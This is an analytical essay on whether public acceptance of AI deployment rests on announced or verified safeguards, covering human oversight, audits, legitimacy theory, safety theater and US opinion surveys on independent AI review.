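# Perceived versus actual safeguards as the basis of legitimacy for AI deployment

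## Legitimacy, safeguards and the gap between appearance and effect

Organizations that use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people usually announce protections. For example, a hospital says that doctors check the system's advice, or a company that builds AI models publishes a policy on dangerous capabilities. These protections should reduce harm and make people willing to accept the system. But a protection can win acceptance without reducing harm, and outsiders can seldom look inside the organization to check whether it works. An *announced safeguard* is a protection that a deployer (the organization using the system) says exists, whatever it does in practice. A *verified safeguard* is one whose operation and effect have been checked by someone independent of the deployer.

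*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, describes two imaginary, understaffed hospitals in the same town that use an AI tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica automates the plans fully, while doctors at BetterTogether review each plan and may change it. Many people would pick BetterTogether, but this description leaves out most of what a patient would need to know, including whether the doctors have time to read the plans and the authority to overrule them, how often they change one, and whether patients are better off when they do.

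In the article's example, DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors on their own in 80%. Among 100 patients, DocBot would get ten plans wrong. If the reviewing doctors fixed five of those but also replaced nine of the 90 good plans with worse ones, BetterTogether would end up with 86 good plans, compared with AutoMedica's 90. When DocBot is right 90% of the time, review helps only if a doctor is more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong plan as to spoil a right one. Real doctors might manage that, since they know things about a patient that the software doesn't. But BetterTogether could truthfully say "our doctors review every plan" whether or not the reviews improved the plans overall.

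Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, to prevent or minimize risks to those protected interests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. In-Mind interprets the Act to mean that oversight should lower the risk, and that the lower risk should then build trust. But if the mere presence of a doctor builds trust, people could trust a system without noticing that oversight has failed to lower the risk.

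### Legitimacy as belief and as justification

*Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, uses two questions to distinguish two senses of "legitimacy": why do people put up with others' power over them, and should they? *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision or deployment is proper and that they should accept it. A decision or deployment has *normative legitimacy* if it is in fact justified, whatever people believe.

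The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of legitimacy as belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Weber, a regime is legitimate when its members have faith in it, whether from tradition, devotion to a leader or confidence in its legality. Normative accounts need a standard other than belief, and philosophers disagree about which one. John Rawls asked whether the use of coercive power is justified. Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would. Raz had governments in mind, but the idea applies fairly well to the hospitals: patients already have reason to want to recover, so the test is whether following BetterTogether's plans helps them do so.

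David Beetham's position falls between the two. He holds that power is legitimate only if people can justify it in terms of what they believe; believing it legitimate is not enough. Suppose patients accept BetterTogether because they think its doctors catch mistakes. If the doctors catch none, the arrangement fails by the patients' own standard, even if they go on accepting it. We can reach this conclusion without choosing between Rawls and Raz.

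Research on organizations mostly follows Weber. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in 1995 as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some social system. In the 2016 chapter *Organizational Legitimacy*, Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues note that many scholars have since dropped "desirable" because it confuses legitimacy with status and reputation. They prefer "perceived appropriateness". They also distinguish organizations that people have actively judged to be proper from those they merely take for granted. This distinction matters when interpreting surveys, because a survey makes people judge. Respondents who have just rated the arrangement 70 out of 100 have judged it, unlike patients who have never wondered who reads the treatment plans.

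*Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?* (Tyler, 2007) reviews several decades of psychological research on courts and police, including interviews with 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles about their recent dealings with either. It finds that people who lose are more likely to accept the result if they think the authority reached it justly, and that their view of the procedure affects acceptance more than whether the outcome favored them. They look for a chance to state their case, neutrality, respectful treatment, and signs that the authority means well. MacCoun (2005), in a separate review, reports the same "fair process effect" even where the process people want is slow or costly. However, later work on judges, which Waldman and Martin cite in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), found that people who disagree with a ruling tend to think the court less legitimate.

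All this evidence concerns procedures as people experience them. On the University of Virginia law podcast Common Law, Tyler advised anyone who wants acceptance to create procedures that people "will experience as being fair". Experience is a decent guide to fairness in a courtroom, because the losing party can see whether the judge listens. It is a weaker guide for a patient at BetterTogether, who does not watch the doctor read DocBot's plan.

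### Trust, trustworthiness and fairness

Studies of AI systems often measure attitudes close to legitimacy rather than legitimacy itself. Waldman and Martin distinguish these related concepts. Judgments of fairness concern who gets what, how the decision was made and how the decision-maker treated people. Judgments of trustworthiness depend on ability, good will and integrity. A patient can think BetterTogether's procedure is fair because every plan gets the same review, and still not trust BetterTogether with a difficult diagnosis. A result about one of these attitudes is therefore only indirect evidence about the others.

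*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust in AI in terms of a "contract", meaning a stated or implied expectation such as accurate diagnosis or equal treatment across races. To trust a system to keep a contract, a person must believe that it can and must accept being vulnerable if it does not. Trust therefore requires perceived risk, so a survey whose respondents have nothing at stake may not be measuring trust in this sense. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and neither trust nor trustworthiness guarantees the other.

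Trust is *warranted*, in their terms, when trustworthiness causes it. Their example is an AI tool with a polished interface. Well-funded tools tend to have both good interfaces and good predictions, so people who trust a tool for its polish will often be right. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse, these users would trust the tool just as much, so their trust was unwarranted even while the tool was good. The same problem arises for safeguards when trust rests on a hospital's announcement instead of an interface.

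### The safeguards and what each should prevent

Six kinds of safeguard recur in research and policy. The last belongs to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

| Safeguard | What it is | What it should prevent | How it can exist and still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Telling people that an AI system took part in a decision | Hidden use that nobody can question | The notice comes too late, or nobody reads it |
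| Human oversight | A person reviews outputs and can change or stop them | Harm from wrong or discriminatory outputs | The reviewer lacks time, knowledge or authority |
| Appeal | A route to a fresh decision | Errors that stand because nobody looks twice | Few people learn of it, or the second look copies the first |
| Audit | A structured check against stated criteria, by the company's own staff or outsiders | Faults that show only across many cases, such as bias against a group | The criteria miss the fault, or managers ignore the findings |
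| Certification | A seal or statement from some body that a system meets a standard | Reliance on poor systems that buyers cannot inspect | The standard is weak, or the system changes after the seal |
| Safety framework | A frontier AI company's published policy on which risks trigger which protections | Use of a model whose dangers outrun its protections | The company misjudges its own thresholds or rewrites them |

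*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of human oversight: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A company could describe any of these as "human oversight", but a patient would probably picture a doctor approving each plan.

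In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding goal is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A more demanding goal is to catch individual errors. The most demanding is for the human and the system together to outperform either alone, which requires the person to leave correct outputs unchanged as well as fix wrong ones. Whatever the goal, the overseer must understand when to act and have the power to do so. By this standard, the number of reviewers or reviewed cases shows that oversight took place, but not whether it reduced harm.

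### Four combinations of belief and effect

People may believe in a safeguard or doubt it, whether or not it works. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, but these four simple cases show what is at stake.

People's belief in a safeguard matches its effect when the safeguard they rely on works. Gaube and colleagues sketch a hospital where an AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool's accuracy. Patients who count on these staff to catch missed bleeds are not deceived if the staff do catch them.

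Critics worry most about safeguards that people believe in but that fail. At BetterTogether, this would be a doctor who signs every plan but cannot change any, while patients trust the plans more because of the signature. In-Mind points out that patients may also wrongly assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's reasoning, or that they could persuade the doctor to choose a different treatment. Critics call this kind of measure safety theater because it reassures people but does little to reduce the risk.

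Sometimes a safeguard fails and people know it. Applicants to a benefits office, for example, might stop appealing automated decisions because the appeals desk has never reversed one. Jacovi and Miller would call this warranted distrust. They consider it desirable when a system cannot keep its contract, and it at least stops people from relying on a protection they do not have.

People may also distrust a safeguard that works. Suppose a city hires outside auditors to check its fraud-detection software. They find that it flags residents of immigrant neighborhoods too often, and the city fixes it. The residents have heard such assurances before and assume the audit is a whitewash. Their doubt may be reasonable given the city's record, but it is wrong this time. Jacovi and Miller warn that people who trust a system less than it deserves will not use it. Unfortunately, the city also learns that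 paying for a real audit gained it no more acceptance than a sham one would have.

### How vignette and conjoint experiments work

Much of the evidence on acceptance comes from *vignette experiments*, in which respondents rate short descriptions of hypothetical cases whose details vary at random. Waldman and Martin showed each respondent thirty cases. Each case described a public decision, such as which potholes to fix or which prisoners to parole, along with the source of the data, the error rate and the kind of governance, if any. Some respondents read about decisions made by a group of people, and others about decisions made by a computer program. They gave each decision a single rating for legitimacy. Because the details vary independently, cases that mention human review are, on average, similar in their other details to cases that don't, so the difference in average ratings estimates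 how much mentioning review changes perceived legitimacy.

A *conjoint experiment* asks people to choose between options, usually shown side by side, whose attributes vary at random. For example, a respondent might choose between a hospital with an outside audit and a 5% error rate and one with doctor review and an 8% error rate. From many such choices, researchers can work out how much accuracy people would give up for a particular safeguard.

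*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested whether survey answers match what people do. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on individual citizenship applications, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. The researchers asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants. In the most accurate design, a side-by-side conjoint, the estimated effects of the applicants' attributes were on average within two percentage points of the effects in the referendums.

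By contrast, *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) found that German employers' survey answers did not correspond well with their earlier behavior. The researchers sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers offering apprenticeships, recorded the replies, and eight weeks later asked the same employers to assess nearly identical applicants in a survey. 480 employers completed it, and filtering out careless respondents did not improve the match. The Swiss voters had decided from a leaflet that read much like a survey vignette, but few people read such a description when they encounter an AI system. So it seems safest to treat these experiments as evidence about which announcements change people's judgments, and to be much more cautious about using them to predict what people would then do.

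Respondents also infer details that a description leaves out. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that when researchers call an imaginary country a democracy, respondents become more likely to place it in Europe. A respondent who learns that doctors review DocBot's plans may likewise infer that the hospital is rich or well run, and rate that instead of the review. Telling respondents to think in the abstract does not prevent such inferences. Stating the other details helps, but mainly with inferences about those details and closely related ones.

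Respondents may infer that a reviewed system makes fewer errors. This inference is slightly different, since review is supposed to reduce errors. Researchers can control for it by stating the error rate. If mentioning review still raises acceptance when respondents know that rate, they probably value something other than accuracy, such as having a person to answer for the decision.

### A test in two parts

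To find out whether acceptance depends on a safeguard working, researchers have to vary the safeguard's announcement and its effectiveness separately. They can change the announcement while keeping effectiveness constant, then do the reverse, and see whether acceptance changes in each case. For the second test, they can use Jacovi and Miller's protocol, which measures trust before and after making the system actually better or worse. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

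| | Acceptance changes with effectiveness | Acceptance does not change with effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance changes with the announcement** | Both matter, and their sizes need comparing | Acceptance rests on the announcement |
| **Acceptance does not change with the announcement** | Acceptance follows what the safeguard does | Acceptance rests on something else, such as the stakes or dislike of AI |

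Most studies can test only how announcing a safeguard affects acceptance. A vignette that describes the doctors' review as thorough changes only what participants are told about it. Testing whether a safeguard's actual effectiveness matters requires a working system in which reviewers catch more errors in one condition than in another. People must also be able to learn of the difference, for example through their own experience of mistakes or a published error rate. If they can't, patients who go on trusting a useless review are not being foolish, since nothing they could see has changed, but their acceptance still gives the hospital no reason to fix the review.

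## Theory of why announced safeguards persuade and whether belief in them is enough

BetterTogether's patients have to guess how good its doctors' reviews are from what they can see, and the hospital controls most of that. Psychologists have studied how people make such guesses, and sociologists have studied why organizations set up protections that do little and why outsiders rarely check them.

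### Inferring trustworthiness from cues

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, use a Trustworthiness Assessment Model to describe how people judge AI systems. A system's *actual trustworthiness* is how well it meets a person's own standards for a task. Nobody can observe this directly, so people form a *perceived trustworthiness* from cues such as a published error rate, a company logo, a smooth interface or a colleague's opinion. The model borrows from research on how we judge personality, as when we meet someone talkative in colorful clothes and conclude that they are extraverted.

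The guess will be accurate only if relevant cues (ones that correlate with actual trustworthiness) are available and the person detects them and weighs them properly. At BetterTogether, the most relevant cue would probably be a comparison of patients' results with and without review, but the hospital may never have made one. If it did, and put the numbers on page 40 of an annual report, few patients would find them. A patient who did might still give more weight to one pleasant visit. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people's view of a system more than large-scale testing did.

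The sentence "our doctors review every plan" is easy to find and understand, but it is weak evidence that the doctors review plans carefully. A hospital whose doctors sign plans unread can say it as easily as one whose doctors catch mistakes. Signaling theory in economics deals with this kind of problem.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review evidence that people form impressions of competence and morality from minimal cues, often automatically, and that irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. Making a system's workings easier to interpret should make it more worthy of trust, but the evidence on whether people then trust it more is mixed.

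Many cues reach patients secondhand, through a developer's accuracy figures, a certifier's label or a manager's speech. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. They save people the work of assessing a system themselves, but the source may be lying, as Volkswagen did about its emissions, or mistaken. The source may also have different standards than the patient. Suppose a system classifies melanoma correctly 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A label that gives only the average could be true but still mislead a dark-skinned patient who wants 90%. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) also warns that well-meant cues can harm people, and blames designers who assume "ideal users" who can perfectly assess a system from the information provided.

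The model is more useful for listing where a judgment can go wrong than for predicting results. It fits whether or not announcing review raises acceptance, because we infer from the result how much weight people gave the cue. But it does explain why acceptance need not follow effectiveness. When BetterTogether improves its reviews, patients' acceptance doesn't change until some cue changes too.

### Safeguards adopted for show

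*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), the classic account of the organization's side, argues that organizations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because society expects a proper organization to have them. The prevailing theory had been that organizations have these structures because they coordinate the work. Meyer and Rowan called the expectations "myths" because people take them for granted without looking at results. An organization that conforms gains legitimacy and resources whether or not the new structure works. For example, No Smoking signs protect an organization from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them, and econometric forecasts reassure investors who may never read them.

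Structures adopted for this reason often fit the actual work badly, and close inspection would reveal the misfit. So organizations *decouple* the two. They keep the formal structure, let daily work depart from it, and avoid measuring results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their goal as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies accept credentials at face value because this is more stable than inspecting everything.

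A hospital that used DocBot with no medical review would look negligent. Appointing reviewers fixes that immediately, even if they never catch a mistake, and measuring how many they catch could prove embarrassing. The law can also encourage nominal review. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions without consent. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, explains critics' worry that if even nominal human involvement exempts a system from this rule, organizations can have someone rubber-stamp its outputs. An EU advisory body on data protection responded that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

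Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate learned nothing. The outputs of AI systems also vary in how easily people can judge them. Drivers soon notice when a route planner sends them the wrong way, but patients seldom find out whether another treatment would have worked when the one an AI system recommended fails.

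Meyer and Rowan think that people who assume one another's good faith often make things work informally, and they call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". For example, a doctor at BetterTogether who knows that patients count on the reviews may try harder at them. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse in the long run, and they offer hypotheses for others to test rather than data.

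A doctor who signs plans unread is ignoring the hospital's policy, but one who follows it and reads every plan carefully may still improve none of them. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* calls this second problem a gap between means and ends, and argues that it is now more common and more consequential than a gap between policy and practice. Organizations are under growing pressure to do what their policies require, and an inspector who confirms that they do could still fail to notice that the policies don't achieve their purpose.

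### Auditing as ritual

Outsiders who doubt a safeguard will probably ask for an audit. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that audits can also reassure people without evidence that the audits work. By then, Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot watch all the work these organizations do, so they mostly check each organization's own controls: whether it has a procedure, and whether records show that staff followed it. Organizations then learn to produce the procedures and records that auditors can check.

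Power called auditing a ritual of verification. The public takes comfort in knowing that an audit happened, though few people know what the auditor did or how often audits find problems. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people usually demand more auditing and rarely ask whether audits can work at all.

An auditor at BetterTogether would probably ask for the log of doctors' signatures, which is easy to check. Doctors would soon learn to sign on time, but the log would not show whether they had thought about the plans. Power saw two ways such audits can go wrong. Staff may prepare paperwork for the auditors and otherwise carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Or doctors may reorganize their work around the audit and spend their time on whatever the log records.

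Power bases his argument more on an interpretation of British institutions than on measurements of how much audits reassure people. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he responds to criticisms about how these effects persist with a model in which the audit trail itself shapes what organizations do. Some audits also have real consequences. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that managers have a reason to behave well because they know they will suffer if auditors qualify their accounts.

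### From security theater to safety theater

The term "safety theater" adapts "security theater", which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, describes as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, credits him with coining the phrase. A later version, which Mother Jones' *security theater* (2009) quotes, drops the reference to design and covers any measure that makes people feel safer without improving their security. Schneier's example there is the guard who looks at photo IDs in an office lobby. The difference matters for AI safeguards because a hospital that sincerely expects its reviews to catch mistakes has not designed them as theater, but its sincerity does not make patients safer.

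Schneier's 2007 essay defends some security theater. While visiting friends with a new baby, he noticed that the hospital had put a radio tag on each baby's ankle to set off an alarm if anyone carried the child out. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly one in 375,000 births, while one in 145 died in infancy. Schneier thought the tags were mainly there to reassure mothers. He approved because the tags were cheap and the mothers' fear far exceeded the risk, so reassurance brought their feelings closer to the facts. He says much the same about tamper-resistant drug packaging, which a syringe can defeat, and about the National Guard troops who stood in airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks.

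Schneier still considers most security theater a bad trade, because it costs more than it is worth or makes people feel safer than they are. Defending it also depends on knowing the real risk. Hospitals have decades of figures on infant abductions, but the people offering reassurance about a newly deployed AI system may not know whether the public is too frightened or not frightened enough.

Writers on AI have added the terms *human-washing* and *safety-washing*. Human-washing means using nominal human review to make an automated process look acceptable. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post, defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it isn't. One of its examples is a company that features its safety team in the media but gives the team little power.

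### How a weak safeguard can do harm

A useless safeguard can do harm, because people who believe in it may drop other precautions. A patient who would have asked for a second opinion may not ask if a doctor has already signed the plan. Schlicker and colleagues note that overestimating a system can reduce vigilance and oversight. This could affect staff as well as patients, if the doctors who review the plans and the auditor who checks the log each rely on the other to catch mistakes.

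Theater can also take resources from protections that work. *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007) reports that the US Transportation Security Administration stopped confiscating cigarette lighters after two years. Its chief, Kip Hawley, called the practice "security theater" and acknowledged that it had wasted resources, since terrorists could ignite a bomb with small batteries instead. BetterTogether's doctors could see patients or test DocBot in the hours they spend signing plans.

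Reassurance may also reduce the pressure on companies and lawmakers to make AI systems safe. According to *Beware safety-washing*, a company that wins approval by calling its product safe has less reason to do the costly work of making it safe. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight legitimize flawed systems without fixing them. Legislators who have required a human reviewer may feel they have dealt with the problem.

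If the public discovers that a safeguard was a sham, the organization could lose more trust than it gained. Meyer and Rowan say that inspection can undermine legitimacy by revealing what happens behind the formal structure. The damage might spread to hospitals whose reviews are good, since patients cannot tell them from hospitals whose reviews are a sham. This harm is more speculative than the others because it depends on someone finding out, and decoupled organizations avoid the inspections that would expose them.

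Reassurance can lead more people to use a flawed system, which can increase the total number of errors even when the safeguard does some good.

### A hypothetical calculation

In a hypothetical example, a hospital offers an AI system to 1,000 people, of whom 400 accept. The system is wrong in 10% of cases, so it makes 40 errors. The hospital then announces a safeguard that reduces the error rate to 9.5% and persuades 200 more people to accept. With 600 people now using the system, it makes 57 errors.

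Errors among users equal uptake times the error rate. For the total not to rise, the error rate has to fall by at least the fraction

1 − (old uptake ÷ new uptake) = 1 − (400 ÷ 600) ≈ 33%.

Uptake grew by half, so the safeguard would have had to cut the error rate from 10% to about 6.7% to keep the total number of errors from rising. It cut the rate by only a twentieth, to 9.5%.

This sum leaves out that each user is slightly safer than before, and that the system presumably has benefits, such as speed, which now reach more people. More importantly, it leaves out what the 200 newcomers would otherwise have done, which might have gone wrong too. In the DocBot example, doctors working alone were wrong 20% of the time.

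| | No safeguard | Safeguard announced |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the system | 400 | 600 |
| Error rate among users | 10% | 9.5% |
| Errors among users | 40 | 57 |
| Errors among all 1,000 people, if the alternative is wrong 20% of the time | 160 | 137 |
| Errors among all 1,000 people, if the alternative is wrong 5% of the time | 70 | 77 |

With these numbers, the announcement reduces total errors if the alternative is wrong more than 8.5% of the time. Announcing a useless safeguard, which left the error rate at 10%, would still reduce errors if the alternative were wrong more than 10% of the time. Schneier's defense applies in these cases because people were avoiding something better than what they had. But anyone using that defense needs to know both error rates, and a hospital that knows them could simply tell patients what they are.

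The calculation also assumes that the newcomers are like the first 400. If they had stayed away because their cases were unusual, the system might do worse for them.

### Whether acceptance is enough

Suppose BetterTogether's reviews catch nothing, and consider two versions of the hospital. The managers of the honest hospital ran a careful trial in which reviews caught many mistakes. The doctors' workload has since doubled, and the reviews have stopped working without the managers knowing. The managers of the deceptive hospital have always known that doctors sign plans unread. Patients at both hospitals believe the same thing, accept the arrangement equally and get equally bad plans.

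One argument that acceptance is enough appeals to its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust notes that the value trust produces may justify it. People who accept an arrangement worry less and cooperate more. Laux explains that regulators can treat trust as an end in itself, because people who trust a technology are more likely to use it and so realize its supposed economic and social benefits. On this view, the two hospitals seem to differ little until someone exposes the deceptive one. If the alternative is bad enough, both announcements do good. One could object that lying damages trust in the long run, but the strength of this objection depends on how often liars get caught.

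Another argument is that acceptance matters in itself, because people have a claim to decide which risks they run. This explains why we would need a strong reason to overrule a patient who knowingly prefers BetterTogether to AutoMedica, its more accurate automated rival. But the patients in our two cases agreed to reviews that catch mistakes, and neither hospital provides such reviews. The honest hospital at least tried to let them choose. Respect for people's decisions counts against the deceptive hospital because it manipulated their choice.

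O'Neill argues that trust benefits those who place it only if they place it well, so it is not good in itself. Misplaced trust can, however, be very useful to "those in the business of duping others". In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim and proposed more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. Polls showing that people trust an institution are not evidence that it deserves trust.

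Both hospitals fail this test, for different reasons. O'Neill wants people to look for evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. The deceptive hospital lacks honesty, while the honest hospital's managers say what they believe but are no longer reliable on this point. Its patients may have judged sensibly on the evidence they had and still misplaced their trust. O'Neill's standard is demanding because institutions must both be trustworthy and give non-experts evidence they can use.

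David Beetham objected that equating legitimacy with belief would let a government become legitimate by improving its propaganda. He asked instead whether power follows established rules, whether people's own beliefs can justify those rules, and whether people show consent through their actions. Both hospitals fail by their patients' own standard, and the deceptive one probably also breaks rules against misleading patients. But if patients value a doctor's signature for its own sake, their beliefs could justify even a review that catches nothing.

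Bernard Williams went further and asked where beliefs come from. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he defended what he called the critical theory principle, which holds that acceptance of a justification does not count if the power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. Williams had coercive power in mind, such as that of a state that teaches its subjects to approve of it. A hospital is a milder case, but it has power over patients and controls what they hear about its reviews. The deceptive hospital clearly fails the test, since it produces the belief it relies on.

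The honest hospital is harder to judge. It also produced its patients' belief, but so would a hospital that truthfully announced excellent reviews. Taken literally, the principle would discount everything deployers say about themselves. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams avoids this problem by asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Patients of the deceptive hospital would give it up at once. Patients of the honest hospital would learn that their belief came from a sound trial that is now out of date, so they would want a new trial but would have no reason to feel manipulated. If an outsider had recently confirmed that the reviews work, patients could learn exactly how they came to hold their belief and still keep it.

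Of these views, only the argument from effects can justify the deceptive hospital, and only when its patients would have done worse elsewhere. Honest managers are less to blame, but their patients still lack the protection they accepted.

### The dispute over human oversight

In a 2024 article, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt find a related confusion in the EU's AI Act. They argue that the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and expects the public's trust to follow. But whether a risk is acceptable depends on what the person judging it is willing to trade for the benefits. A regulator may accept DocBot's 10% error rate because DocBot treats more patients, while a patient with a rare disease may reasonably refuse to trust it. They also doubt that governments can engineer trust this way, because research links trust to many things besides a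 system's risks. People could end up trusting AI in public services too much or too little.

In their In-Mind article about the two hospitals, Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux apply this worry to human review. They see only limited evidence that overseers reduce the risks of AI, but strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt it. Even a purely symbolic human role can make a process feel familiar, as the picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone. They conclude that a human who improves nothing can still create unwarranted trust and help a system spread.

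One reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Laux lists dignity, accountability, autonomy and legitimacy among the reasons people give for it. A patient may want a person to consider their case, explain the plan and answer for it if it goes wrong. If so, preferring BetterTogether despite its lower accuracy isn't necessarily a mistake. Langer, Baum and Laux partly agree, and criticize the AI Act for focusing on risk while neglecting benefits such as explanation and the chance to contest a decision.

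The reply works only when the human actually provides these benefits. It makes little sense to hold a doctor responsible for a plan they can neither explain nor change, and they may just take the blame for the hospital's choices. Dignity seems the hardest to fake because it depends on a person considering the case, which a doctor who signs a plan without reading it has not done. An announcement of human review could therefore mislead patients about several benefits, and a hospital that measured only errors would not notice if most of them were missing.

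Laux proposes that we assume overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and design institutions accordingly. Democracies already do this with elections, courts and limited terms of office. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called it a paradox that such built-in distrust allows trust to grow. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI: overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and work transparently.

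This conflicts with Meyer and Rowan, who think that inspection lowers confidence because it implies that someone might be acting in bad faith. O'Neill noticed a pattern that seems to support them. Public trust generally fell in polls over twenty or thirty years of increasingly strict accountability. O'Neill attributes this partly to some institutions really behaving badly, and partly to the new systems producing reports that ordinary people couldn't use. If that explanation is right, BetterTogether's patients might well trust it more after an inspection, provided the reviews worked and the inspectors reported in plain terms how many mistakes the doctors had caught.

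## Opinion surveys on the safeguards people want

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), conducted on June 18 and 19, 89% of 1,690 US adults supported requiring AI companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The same share wanted companies to publish the results of their safety tests, and 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system that poses a risk. Support for independent review differed little by party, at 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans.

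These questions offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, with no "not sure" option. When another question in the survey asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic, a frontier AI company, more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% replied that they did not know enough about the situation. Some of the 89% probably had no settled view on independent review either, and approving of a safety check is the easy answer for people who haven't made up their minds. But that can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of all respondents chose "strongly support" for both measures, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

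Verasight also asked about its measures without mentioning a drawback. Gallup included one in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep its safety and data security rules for AI even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed. Most people therefore still supported the rules, but slower development is a vague drawback that affects the country as a whole. People might answer differently if the delay affected them directly, for example if they had to wait three more weeks for medical treatment while an auditor finished.

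The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) pairs most proposals with an objection or a rival policy. The institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. It was highest when the alternative was no regulation, which 8% chose. When voters could choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review.

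### Which overseer people trust

There is less agreement about who should do the checking. Gallup let people name several testers, and 72% named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) also finds that Americans of both parties trust independent experts to set limits on AI, while trust in government and industry to regulate it has stayed flat. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, asked Americans who should determine the development of very advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

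In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report on a survey of 2,000 US adults that they conducted for the research organization RAND in March and April 2025. Asked how important it was to have the most capable systems monitored by "a responsible entity", 78% gave a rating of 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. The word "responsible" makes this result harder to interpret, since few people would object to a responsible overseer. When RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, the most common answer was "none of the above".

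Sargent and colleagues interpret not picking an overseer as having no opinion. It could also mean distrust of every option on the list, which included governments, private firms and partnerships but no body of independent experts. Someone might also reasonably want a company to run a system and a regulator to check it. Among people who picked an overseer, more than half chose a multinational or a public-private partnership.

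Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) seems to show more faith in industry. The nonprofit, which rates companies, polled a non-random sample of 1,000 US adults online on August 18. It asked who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety. A federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 23%, while three bodies made up of industry leaders or experts got a combined 42%. In Verasight's survey, by contrast, 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. The list of answers may explain much of the difference. Three of Just Capital's five named bodies consisted of industry people, so anyone who wanted experts from outside the industry had no matching option.

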